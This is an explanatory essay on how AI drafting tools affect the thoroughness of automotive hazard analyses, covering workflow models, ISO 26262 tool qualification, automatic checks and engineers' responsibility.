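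Attention allocation causes most of the loss. In the order Siddique applies the mechanisms, scope framing lowers the total from 95 to 89, attention allocation to 72, confidence asymmetry to 70 and time compression to 68. Siddique describes the combined loss as far greater than the sum of the separate losses, but it is smaller. Acting alone, the mechanisms would lower the total by about 6, 21, 9 and 12 points, which add up to 48, while together they lower it by 27. Once a reviewer has stopped looking for new hazards, the other mechanisms can reduce the total only slightly further.

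A good enough draft avoids the loss altogether. Setting *Q* equal to *h* gives the AI detection rate at which the team does as well as the engineer alone:

*a* = *h*(1 − αβηγ) / (1 − αβηγ*h*) = (0.85 × 0.899) / 0.914 = 0.84

Siddique gives this threshold as 0.74, but that does not follow from the formula. With an AI that finds 74 percent of hazards, *Q* is only 0.76, nine points below the engineer working alone. A threshold of 0.74 would be right if reviewers kept about half of their ability to find missing hazards, but in this example they keep a tenth. With the corrected figure, the AI has to be almost as thorough as the engineer before AI-first work stops doing harm. At Fraunhofer IKS, another German research institute, a structured AI workflow for analysing hazards in collaborative manufacturing performed worse than experts working alone.

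### Three other ways of working

Siddique compares this AI-first arrangement with three alternatives.

In independent analysis, engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and someone merges the lists afterwards. Nobody's search can be framed by a draft they have not read. However, people and AI may share blind spots, for example because both learned from the same accident reports. The model assumes that their errors are linked for a share ρ of hazards, here 0.3, and that everyone misses such a hazard with probability *s*, here 0.4:

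*Q* = 1 − ρ*s* − (1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *a*) = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88

When AI does auxiliary tasks only, engineers do all the analysis and the tool formats tables or checks references to the standard. The danger is that an apparently clerical task turns out to need judgement. A tool that merges duplicate rows might delete one that differed only in mentioning a trailer. If such errors have a probability ε of 0.03 and could affect a share δ of 0.5 of the hazards, the result is:

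*Q* = *h*(1 − εδ) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84

Siddique adds that this arrangement cuts the time spent on the auxiliary work by 30 percent. If ε rises to 0.15, *Q* falls to 0.79 (Siddique gives 0.80).

In human-first work, the engineer completes an analysis and the AI then looks for gaps. The engineer accepts a share *p* of the AI's valid additions, here 0.7. The AI may also follow the engineer's framing, which Siddique calls reverse anchoring, and this removes a share *r* of its ability to find anything new, here 0.3:

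*Q* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *p*(1 − *r*)*a* = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

In these terms, NIT's tool combines AI-first work, in its early list, with human-first work, in its late check.

### Comparing like with like

The published results rank human-first work highest and AI-first work far below everything else, but the conditions differ. The 0.88 for independent analysis is based on three engineers, while the 0.68 for AI-first work is based on one. The 0.90 for human-first work leaves out time compression, although in Siddique's description of human-first work, time compression applies to the engineer's initial analysis. The last two columns below use one engineer throughout, and the final column also multiplies *h* by 0.6 in every row, as the AI-first formula does.

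| Way of working | Published | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI drafts first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent analyses | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human first, AI second | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Human-first work keeps its large lead over AI-first work when the engineer has the full time. With 60 percent of the time, the engineer's initial detection rate drops to 0.51, the AI's additions bring the total to 0.67, and the lead disappears. Under these formulas, human-first work beats AI-first work only if the engineer keeps at least 63 percent of the time, and it beats an unhurried engineer working alone only at 92 percent or more. A company that adopts human-first work but cuts the time from 40 hours to 24 therefore gets almost none of the benefit.

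Siddique expects a smaller cut for independent analysis, about 0.85, because managers can more easily see why it needs the time. With one engineer, that gives 0.81.

The 0.84 for independent analysis with one engineer and full time is below the 0.85 for the engineer alone. This can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't remove hazards the engineer has already found. The formula puts the chance that both miss a hazard at 15.7 percent, higher than the 15 percent chance that the engineer misses it. The assumed blind spots are too large to be consistent with an engineer who finds 85 percent of hazards. The 0.84 results from this fault in the model, so it is no reason to avoid independent analysis. The published comparison also uses the wrong baseline for a team of three. It uses 0.85, but three engineers whose errors were unrelated would find 99.7 percent of the hazards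 without any AI.

The effect of a shorter schedule is also uncertain, because the formulas assume that 60 percent of the time yields 60 percent of the findings. Engineers tend to find the obvious hazards early, so the last hours of an analysis probably yield less than the first. If each hour instead uncovers the same fraction of the remaining hazards, an engineer who finds 85 percent in the full time finds 68 percent in 60 percent of it. Human-first work then reaches 0.78 and AI-first work 0.69, so human-first work leads again. The ranking under time pressure depends on which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither is based on measurements of safety engineers.

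### What the formulas take for granted

The AI-first formula assumes that the engineer keeps every correct finding in the draft. Real reviewers reject some good suggestions, particularly when a list is long and much of it is useless. If they wrongly rejected one correct finding in ten, the AI-first result would fall from 0.68 to 0.61. The human-first formula already assumes that the engineer rejects three in ten, so assuming no wrong rejections in the AI-first formula favours the arrangement that Siddique warns against.

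Medical evidence also suggests that it is too generous to assume reviewers keep all of an AI's correct answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues start from an earlier trial in which physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. The physicians could not have done worse if they had kept all of the model's correct answers.

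The formulas also ignore false alarms. *Q* counts only the real hazards in the final list, so a tool that listed every conceivable event would score a perfect 1. Radpour (2026) defends a similar priority in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a paper about laboratory safety, arguing that a false alarm causes friction while a missed hazard can cause a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a few false alarms, but hundreds would take up the engineer's day and leave less time to look for omissions, which lowers β. A false alarm can also create a danger. If a team accepts a spurious hazard of braking too early and writes a requirement to delay the brakes, the car may stop too late to avoid a pedestrian.

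All hazards also have equal weight, so missing a fatal one counts no more than missing a minor one. In the AI-first formula, a hazard the AI misses is no harder than average for the engineer to find. Some hazards are hard for anyone to find, so this assumption too probably makes AI-first work look better than it is.

By contrast, the assumed human detection rate, *h* = 0.85, may make AI-first work look worse than it is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) took two hospital teams' analyses of how the use of two antibiotics could go wrong and compared them with incidents that staff had reported. The teams used failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the aerospace and car industries in which people list how each step could fail. They had identified the types of 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59 percent. If *h* is 0.59 and everything else is unchanged,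 AI-first work gives 0.67, which is better than the engineer alone. A small set of hospital incidents cannot supply a figure for braking systems, but it shows that 0.85, on which the supposed harm depends, may be too high for unaided experts.

Seven of the nine incidents that the hospital teams had not foreseen were omitted doses. STPA's guidewords include a command not given, which would have prompted the teams to consider omitted doses. A fixed checklist can widen a search without AI, and it can also limit scope framing. Ordinary software could list every combination of command and guideword, so that neither the AI nor the engineer chooses which ones to consider. The software would not supply a command that is missing from the control structure.

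### Whether the order matters in practice

Experiments outside engineering give some support to the claim that people anchor on an AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, clinicians who saw the AI's inferences from the start were at higher risk of anchoring than those who first made a provisional decision. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a similar effect in shopping, where shoppers' ratings followed an AI summary more closely when shoppers read the summary before the user reviews.

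Anchoring on an answer does not necessarily worsen the final result, because the answer may be good. Everett and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 for collaboration and randomly assigned 70 physicians to work through written cases with it in one of two orders. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent after. The difference between 85 and 82 was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored nearly nine points higher.

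This is consistent with Siddique. The AI alone scored about 87 percent, compared with the physicians' 75, and Siddique's formula predicts no harm from AI-first work when the AI is that much better than the person. The trial therefore provides little evidence about cases where the engineer is more thorough than the tool. Its physicians also diagnosed patients from a supplied description, whereas a safety engineer has to find hazards that nobody has described.

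The trial did measure reverse anchoring. When the AI received the physician's answers first, its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it worked first. This happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. A safety team can avoid the problem by having the AI make its list without access to the engineer's analysis and showing the engineer that list only after the engineer has finished. Working first does not rule out harm from consulting the AI, however. In the trial, physicians who worked first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8 percent of cases after consulting it.

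Part of Siddique's argument still holds. In the main example, a reviewer has to find 20 of the 35 hazards missing from the draft to match an engineer working alone, which means keeping about two-thirds of the ability to find them. Siddique's guess that reviewers keep a tenth may be far too low. But if a reviewer only checks the draft's rows, the final list can be no more complete than the draft, however good the decision on each row. It is also reasonable to expect the same tool to help in one arrangement and do harm in another, because the result depends on how much searching the engineer still does. The published ranking is much weaker, since it changes with the number of engineers, the schedule and the person's assumed skill.

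### When a draft widens the search

The competence shadow argument assumes that the engineer would otherwise search broadly for hazards, but a tired or inexperienced analyst may not. Radpour gives the example of a night-shift worker who finds 50 percent of hazards, paired with an AI that finds 70 percent. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss the same 15 percent of hazards (0.5 × 0.3) and together find the other 85 percent.

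This is Siddique's AI-first formula with the shadow removed. Restoring all four mechanisms gives 0.72, still far better than 0.50. Human-first work gives only 0.67 here, because a weak initial analysis adds less than a good draft does. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous errors occur when people defer to a wrong AI output, so the two authors disagree mainly about how often that happens. The more awkward fact for accountability is that the tired engineer would sign a list of 72 hazards, 70 of which came from the tool.

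Evidence on fatigue comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the cohort study *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, detection without AI fell from 13.7 percent in early sessions to 5.7 percent in late ones, while detection with AI stayed at about 22 percent. By contrast, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, found in 1,700 procedures that AI raised detection from 39 to 50 percent in a doctor's first three procedures of the day but not in later ones, perhaps because doctors had grown tired of the alerts. Doctors working without AI in that study did not get worse during the day, so the AI had less fatigue to make up for. An alert on a live image is much easier to act on than a list of 400 hazards.

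Two studies of inexperienced engineers had different results. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) report a randomised experiment with 162 civil and construction engineering students. Those with ChatGPT identified about 40 percent more hazards in building designs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to look for defects, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers, in the requirements for two video games. Accuracy was about 8 percent lower with ChatGPT, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the students saved no significant time.

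The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies used different measures and tasks. Uddin and colleagues counted hazards, so a longer list helped, while Broccia and colleagues used a score that also penalises false alarms. A broad search helps when listing what could go wrong on a building site, but finding a contradiction between two requirements takes close reading. The students in Broccia's study also improved about half as much between sessions when they had started with ChatGPT. This may mean that a beginner who always gets the draft first learns less, even if each analysis is better for it.

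A language model may also widen an expert's search, because its training data covers failures in many industries. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to combine this general knowledge with specialists' knowledge of a particular system. They tested ChatGPT on the STPA of an automatic emergency braking system, with expert involvement ranging from a single brief request to repeated exchanges. ChatGPT was inadequate without expert intervention, but they concluded that experts who interacted with it frequently might do better than experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive, so a tool's setup can narrow the search before any engineer sees the result. Models are much stronger now, but a team can still make that trade-off without noticing.

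The best order may therefore depend on who is doing the analysis. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation of two agents making linked decisions. Joint results were best when a consistent agent, representing AI, followed a simulated person who had done well. After a poor start, the same consistency made results worse, and random exploration worked better. Real language models are neither perfectly consistent nor random, so this is a reason to test different orders with different engineers rather than to give every junior engineer a finished draft.

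### Qualifying the workflow

If the same tool can help or harm depending on how people use it, approving the tool is not enough. Siddique proposes workflow qualification, in which a company shows that its people, AI and time together produce sound analyses. Tool qualification, by contrast, looks mainly at the software and the errors it might introduce. CfAA, a centre for assuring autonomous systems at the University of York, similarly argues that users of generative AI in safety-critical work need to build a wider system around the tool to compensate for its failures, and that the effort may be closer to developing custom software than to using a purchased program.

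The planned standard ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 will cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to the scope given in *Artificial intelligence* by DIN, Germany's standards body. The series is still in preparation. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Siddique criticises an annex to Part 1 for classifying AI output as either correct or incorrect and then assessing whether a person can catch the errors. Under that approach, a hazard list that is plausible and accurate but incomplete does not count as a malfunction.

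Siddique suggests three questions for assessors:

1. Which way of working did the team use for each part of the analysis?
2. If the AI drafted first, is there evidence that it finds enough hazards on comparable tasks to avoid a loss?
3. Where did the safety claims come from, and how many are AI text that people only edited?

An assessor reviewing the HARA for emergency braking could use dated versions to check whether the engineers saved their own hazard list before opening the AI's. The assessor would also need to know how many hours the engineers actually spent, since a human-first procedure may achieve little on a compressed schedule. To show where the claims came from, the team could mark each hazard as found by a person, by the AI or by both. If people added 2 hazards out of 150, either the draft was excellent or the engineers did not search much beyond it. Asking them what they searched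 for and ruled out would help the assessor tell which.

The question about the AI's detection rate is harder to answer. The threshold is 0.84 only if all of Siddique's assumed values are right, so an assessor should not use it, or the printed 0.74, as a pass mark. A company could instead measure directly how many missing hazards reviewers find, whereas AIOLIA's planted contradictions test whether they notice wrong entries. It could take a past project with a well-established hazard list, remove some known hazards from an AI-style draft, and give the draft to engineers who had not worked on the project. In Siddique's example, reviewers would find about 3 of 35 missing hazards, while a team that did as well as an unaided engineer would find 20. Even a small trial could distinguish those outcomes without separate estimates of α, β, η and γ.

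The test should include several AI-drafted analyses of the same function, because one run may omit a hazard that another includes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists this variation among the hazards of AI-assisted analysis, since engineers may rely on a single run as though another would give the same result. The company would also have to repeat the test after changing the model, the schedule or the kind of engineer who does the review. Even then, it can remove from the drafts only hazards that somebody already knows about, so the test will not cover a hazard that the engineers and the AI both miss.

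## The view that automatic checks and tool qualification should carry more of the load

A hazard analysis mixes statements that software can check exactly with statements that need judgement. For example, once engineers have rated severity, exposure and controllability, a short program can look up the ASIL as reliably on row 400 as on row 1, while a tired engineer may become less reliable in later rows. People who hold this view want programs, statistical tests and qualified tools to do the checking wherever they do it better than a person reading row by row, leaving engineers free to concentrate on questions that software cannot settle.

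One reason for this view is the amount of material to check. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe the problem at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops the DriveOS operating system for cars. Its thousands of requirements, designs and test records form tens of millions of pairs that could contradict each other. They estimate that reviewing these manually would take tens of thousands of engineering days. This is plausible, since 5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs, which would take 26,000 eight-hour days to check at one minute each. A company is unlikely to do this by hand, so automatic comparison would mostly add checks that nobody was making.

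Another reason to rely more on automatic checks is that a program's log can show what was checked and against which specification. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that having a human review every AI output does not by itself create this record.

The amount of human attention could also vary with the risk. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) rate each use of a language model by how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. A tool that only retrieves documents needs little more than a plausibility check, while one that generates requirements automatically needs explicit validation and a person to confirm the result.

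### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

ISO 26262 already allows engineers to rely on software such as compilers without inspecting every output. The company must first determine a tool confidence level (TCL), which sets how much evidence it needs before relying on the tool. The rating applies to a particular use, so a chatbot could have one level for formatting tables and another for drafting hazard descriptions.

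1. Engineers describe the use: what they put into the tool, what comes out and what they do with it.
2. They rate the tool impact (TI). TI1 means that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related function nor hide one. Everything else is TI2.
3. They rate the tool error detection (TD), which is their confidence that the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 is high, TD2 is medium and TD3 is low.
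4. They read the confidence level from a grid, which the online guide *Tool Qualification for AI* reproduces:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The company must qualify the tool at TCL2 and TCL3, but not at TCL1. The standard lists four kinds of evidence for this: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the maker developed the tool, validation tests, and development of the tool to a safety standard. Language models fit these poorly. A record of use is weaker evidence once the provider changes the model, and a carmaker can rarely inspect how the provider trained it. Validation tests are probably the most practical choice, but they take time and require a set of known answers.

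### One drafting tool at three confidence levels

Suppose a tool drafts the HARA for emergency braking. If it rates controllability as C1 instead of C2, an event that should be ASIL C is rated ASIL B. If it omits a hazard, no one writes a safety goal for that hazard. The tool impact is therefore TI2, and the tool confidence level depends entirely on error detection.

| What the company assumes | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
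|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the draft systematically | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |
| One engineer reviews every row and catches many errors | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| The engineer and an independent reviewer catch nearly all errors | TD1 | TCL1 | Not required |

The tool makes the same errors in all three rows, which differ only in their assumption about people. Under the most optimistic assumption, the company does not have to qualify the tool.

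ISO 26262 does not define the "high" confidence required for TD1 with a number. Suppose a draft contains 20 wrong ratings. If the engineer catches 90 percent of them and the independent reviewer catches 90 percent of the rest, an average of 0.2 remain. If each catches half, five remain. Two companies with these different results could both claim TD1 in good faith, because neither has measured how many errors its reviewers find. In the audit that Bayerl and colleagues cite, rushed engineers missed every high-priority planted error, so even TD2, which requires medium confidence, would have overstated their ability to detect errors.

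Engineers who hear that a tool has passed its ISO 26262 classification may trust it more and check it less, even though it got TCL1 only because the company assumed they would check its output carefully. An assessor should therefore ask for the evidence behind the TD rating before accepting the TCL. Planting errors in the tool's output to see whether engineers catch them would provide some of that evidence, and Siddique's workflow qualification would test the people and the tool together.

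It also helps to rate different kinds of error separately. A program that recalculates every ASIL justifies TD1 for lookup mistakes, but it provides no confidence that anyone will notice a missing hazard, so that error may deserve TD3. A company that averaged the two ratings would overstate its chance of catching missing hazards, which are the more dangerous error.

### Standards for AI-based tools

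ISO has not yet replaced its 2018 tool rules. Its newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a chapter on confidence in the software tools that engineers use to build AI models for the vehicle, such as a network that recognises pedestrians. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope. A team could apply the chapter to the training software behind its emergency braking camera, but ISO did not write it for a language model that drafts the HARA.

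The older classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes the gap easier to see. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted this technical report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report assigns usage level A to AI inside a safety-related system, B to AI used only during development, C to AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, and D to AI that cannot affect one. A hazard-drafting tool belongs in B, but ISO matches the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A and C and omits B.

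The technical report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and for Class II engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with extra methods. For Class III, the report offers no set of methods known to reduce the risk enough. An assessor would have to decide which class a large language model belongs to. The certification company Nemko notes that the technical report is guidance with no mandatory requirements.

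The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements. According to DIN, those in Part 1 will cover processes, methods and architectures. Engineers are meant to use it alongside their own industry's safety standard, so for vehicles it would supplement ISO 26262. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance with a similar scope. Until the series appears, each company has to work out how rules written for conventional tools apply to a language model.

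### Matching the check to the task

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, offers a more detailed way to do this. It divides a project into small units of work and gives each unit one arrangement for using or excluding AI. The examples here apply the arrangements to emergency braking.

| Arrangement | How the result gets accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | A program with fixed rules checks the AI output | Every brake command has an entry for every guideword |
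| Type B | A statistical gate, tested on a labelled sample, accepts or rejects the AI output | Sorting driving situations into relevant and irrelevant |
| Type C, adjudicate | A named person accepts or rejects an AI draft | A controllability rating |
| Type C, assist | A named person produces the result, with AI advice | Judging whether the test evidence is sufficient |
| Type D | An established tool without AI produces the result | Looking up the ASIL |
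| Type E | People work without AI | An independent hazard list |

Each unit has a record of its requirement, its check, the evidence that the check works and, where one applies, a fallback for rejected output. If any of that evidence is missing, the team does the work without AI.

Under Type A, if the checking program is correct, everything it accepts satisfies the written rule, no matter how unreliable the model is. The weak point is the rule itself, because a program can confirm that every hazardous event has a safety goal, but engineers have to judge whether that goal would prevent the harm.

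Type B suits repetitive work for which experts can label a sample. Suppose a gate accepts some AI outputs and sends the rest to an engineer. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, the company needs to check 299 accepted outputs and find no errors, the same number as in the driver test that would support C1. If it finds one error, it needs 473. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995 with no errors. If the gate accepts only 60 percent of outputs, experts have to label about 500 to get 299 accepted ones. They also have to repeat the test after a material change to the model or to the kind of case it handles. A gate that passes the test could still let through four wrong rows in 400, and the engineer would not know which rows were wrong.

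Tan also derives a condition for when a gate improves on the existing process:

improvement ≥ *P* × (*q* − η − γ)

*P* is the share of AI outputs that the gate accepts, and *q* is the share of those cases that engineers would get wrong without AI. η is the share of accepted outputs that break the written rule, and γ is the share that satisfy the rule but fail the real requirement. The formula assumes that people handle the rejected cases as well as they would without AI.

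With illustrative values of 0.6 for *P*, 5 percent for *q*, 1 percent for η and 2 percent for γ, the share of correct results rises by at least 1.2 percentage points. If γ is 6 percent, the process with AI does worse than the engineers. Better software can reduce η to zero, but γ depends on how well someone translated a safety requirement into a rule, and often can't be measured. The comparison also has to use the engineers' error rate on the accepted cases. A gate that accepts only easy cases may prevent few errors, because engineers would have got nearly all of those cases right.

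### What automatic checks catch

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam in an aircraft wing. Of the 17 units of work, one was Type A, ten were Type C and six were Type D. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry, and the first version passed all 23 automatic checks. Tan had already tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs, and it gave the expected result each time.

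The highest stress that counted towards the criterion was 246.5 megapascals, far below the material's limit of 469. Tan had also decided in advance that the result must change by no more than 5 percent when the computer model divided the spar into smaller pieces. It changed by 25.9 percent, so the program withheld a pass and referred the question to a person. Someone who looked only at the wide margin could easily have approved the result.

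The run also exposed a gap in the rule Tan had approved. The rule excluded the clamped end of the spar, where Tan expected unreliable stress peaks, but a similar peak appeared unexpectedly at the other end, where the load was applied. The evidence comes from only one run, in which Tan also made the engineering judgements. Without a manual analysis for comparison, the evidence cannot show whether the framework saves time or prevents errors.

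Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, wanted to identify the changes when a customer sends a new version of a long vehicle requirements specification. A single prompt asking a model to do everything missed critical changes. They adopted four principles: divide the work into small tasks with defined inputs and outputs, use ordinary software where it works well, combine several AI answers, and check each answer against conditions that any correct answer must meet.

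In their process, ordinary software splits both documents into sections. A model identifies which old sections correspond to a new one and returns only their numbers. Software then fetches the text, and a model lists the changes with word-for-word excerpts. They tested the matching step on two versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing development processes, using answers that engineers had revised. The combined proposals of three models included 79 percent of the relevant sections. A word-similarity check then removed weak matches, along with a few correct ones. Of the matches that remained, 87 percent were correct.

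About one in five relevant sections was therefore missing before the comparison began. The models were fairly small, so current ones may do better, although Cheng and colleagues found that larger models reduced such problems without eliminating them. Their checks can also identify likely errors but can't rule errors out.

Software is much better than people at catching errors that break an exact rule. When Cheng and colleagues used AI to update a design model for emergency braking, the AI sometimes replaced a double colon with a full stop, which made the file unusable. A person could easily overlook that, but the compiler rejected it every time, and the system went back to the last version that had passed.

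*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, applies similar controls to hazard analysis. A language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as missing entries, unverified standards, exaggerated confidence and vague words like "adequate". If errors remain, the tool does not create a PDF or email the report unless an engineer overrides the block with a written reason. The tool saves that reason, and the engineer can always read the draft.

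The researchers tested the tool's instructions with 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a citation, and graded 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding 21 rules specific to hazard analysis raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe responses from 10 to 80 percent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised the average only to 1.05. This is good evidence that specific rules improve what a model writes, but practising safety engineers did not score the analyses, so it does not show that the tool finds more hazards.

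### NVIDIA's AI reviewer

NVIDIA chose to start with AI that checks human work. Its tool reviews DriveOS software requirements for decomposition, correctness, completeness and consistency. It reports possible defects but cannot edit a requirement, and Di Miscio and Saracino write that the "human decides". Because the human work comes first, this approach reduces the competence shadow.

Of the tool's eight processing stages, five are conventional software, two combine conventional software with AI, and one relies mainly on language models. Di Miscio and Saracino recommend tuning the tool to miss as few defects as possible, even if that produces more false alarms. They argue that an unnecessary second look is a small burden, but hundreds of them would add up to a significant one.

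Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2, because it could hide an error, and TD1, so they expect TCL1. They justify TD1 with safeguards in the tool, checks on its inputs and outputs, workflow rules, and later engineering activities that should catch what it misses. They don't show how many missed defects these safeguards would find, and several of the safeguards depend on people. They also name complacency as a danger when the tool overlooks a defect, and say that a company must not use the tool as its only evidence that requirements are adequate. That limit is sensible for a tool with no formal qualification.

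NVIDIA plans to let AI generate requirements later, with AI reviewers checking them and people overseeing both. The company should then repeat the tool classification, because an engineer who sees a requirement only after AI has written and checked it is less likely to notice a problem the AI reviewer missed than an engineer who wrote the requirement.

### Hazards that no check looks for

Critics object that automatic checks confirm form and traceability, while the most dangerous error may be a hazard missing from the document. Software can verify that every listed hazard has a rating, a safety goal and a test. A document that omits the hazard of braking hard with a trailer can still pass all of those checks.

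The slots in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* do not remove this weakness, because the language model also draws the control structure. In tests on three systems, including emergency braking, one model produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and another produced 183, although both completed every slot. In another case, a model returned incomplete text for eight slots and the tool recorded them as not applicable. A reader can find this in the log, but someone who reads only the table could conclude there was no hazard.

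Defenders can reply that people also miss omissions, and that software can find some of them by comparing the draft with an outside source. A company could keep a list of hazards from earlier braking projects and accident reports, and have a program flag each one that a new HARA neither includes nor explicitly rules out. The program would flag the trailer hazard if an earlier team had recorded it, but it could not find a hazard that nobody had recorded.

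They also argue that automatic checks give engineers more time to search for new hazards. This works only if managers leave them that time and someone is responsible for the whole search. Tan warns that if a reviewer looks only at what the software does not cover, both may miss some requirements because each is assumed to cover them. Passing every automatic check is therefore no evidence that a hazard list is complete. It is still better for software to do those checks than for an engineer to spend time on them.

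### When AI models miss the same hazards

Using a second AI model to check the first works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a drafting model misses 10 hazards and a reviewing model normally finds 90 percent of hazards. If their errors are unrelated, one hazard remains on average. If six of the ten are of a kind that neither model can detect, the reviewer finds 90 percent of the other four, and 6.4 remain on average.

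There is good reason to expect language models to share errors. Tan cites Kim and colleagues, who found in 2025 that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those made by different companies. Tan also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Buying the drafting tool and the reviewing tool from different suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it seems.

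Models do not share every error, however. Cheng and colleagues found more relevant sections by combining three models than by using one. NVIDIA's engineers suggest voting among models to reduce false alarms, but keeping only the findings that most models agree on may discard a hazard that only one model noticed. Keeping every finding is safer for a hazard list, though it creates more false alarms.

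Tan's answer is to treat agreement between models as a signal and to test, against known answers, how often agreeing models are right. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses disagreement instead, showing the engineer where models differ. This also needs care, because some of the apparent disagreement was only different wording. The tool's word-matching method had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compared meanings.

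A check is more independent when it does not use a language model. A compiler, a driver test or a measurement of braking distance does not share a model's blind spots, although a person who relies on the model to design the test can still introduce them.

### What people still have to decide

People have to decide what the analysis covers, which harms matter and whether the control structure matches the real car. They also turn each safety requirement into a rule that software can check, and judge what the rule leaves out. They decide whether there is enough evidence for the claimed error detection rating, what to do when a check is inconclusive, and whether to override a gate. Cheng and colleagues also leave the final safety sign-off to people.

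These decisions would be fewer than the rows in a HARA, but each would have wider effects. An engineer who wrongly accepts 20 successful driver tests as proof of C1 makes one bad rating. If someone builds the same mistake into an automatic check, the check approves that rating in every project that uses it. The person who wrote the rule may work in another department or for the tool's supplier, and the engineer who signs the HARA may never have seen the rule.

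## The view that engineers can answer only for what they control

An engineer who signs a HARA may have had no say in which AI tool drafted it, how the company set up the tool or how much time it allowed for review. People who hold this view think it fair to blame the engineer for an error only if the engineer knew enough to notice it, had the skill and time to look for it, and had the authority to act on it. They hold the company responsible for the effects of the tool and schedule it chose.

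Suppose an AI tool drafts a 400-row HARA for emergency braking. The company sells the car with a tow bar, but no row covers hard braking with a trailer attached. A safety engineer has four hours to review the draft and approves it, and an independent assessor accepts it. A year after release, a car towing a caravan brakes hard for a shadow on the road. The caravan swings into the next lane and kills a motorcyclist.

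The engineer's name is on the HARA, but how much blame they deserve depends on other facts. The engineer may not have known about the tow bar, which was missing from the item definition. Someone who has never worked on towing may not realise what a trailer does when the car brakes hard. Four hours for 400 rows leaves no time to look for hazards that are not on the list. An engineer who expects to lose a promotion for delaying the launch is not really free to refuse.

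These conditions could become an easy excuse. The engineer did not know about the trailer hazard, but did know that nobody had searched for missing hazards, and signed anyway. A sign-off such as "I checked the 400 rows but did not look for other hazards" would have been better. The safety manager would then have had to find more time or knowingly accept the risk. An engineer who conceals the limits of a review deserves some of the blame, even if the company caused those limits.

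### Matthias's responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

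A machine that keeps learning in use can break this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer.

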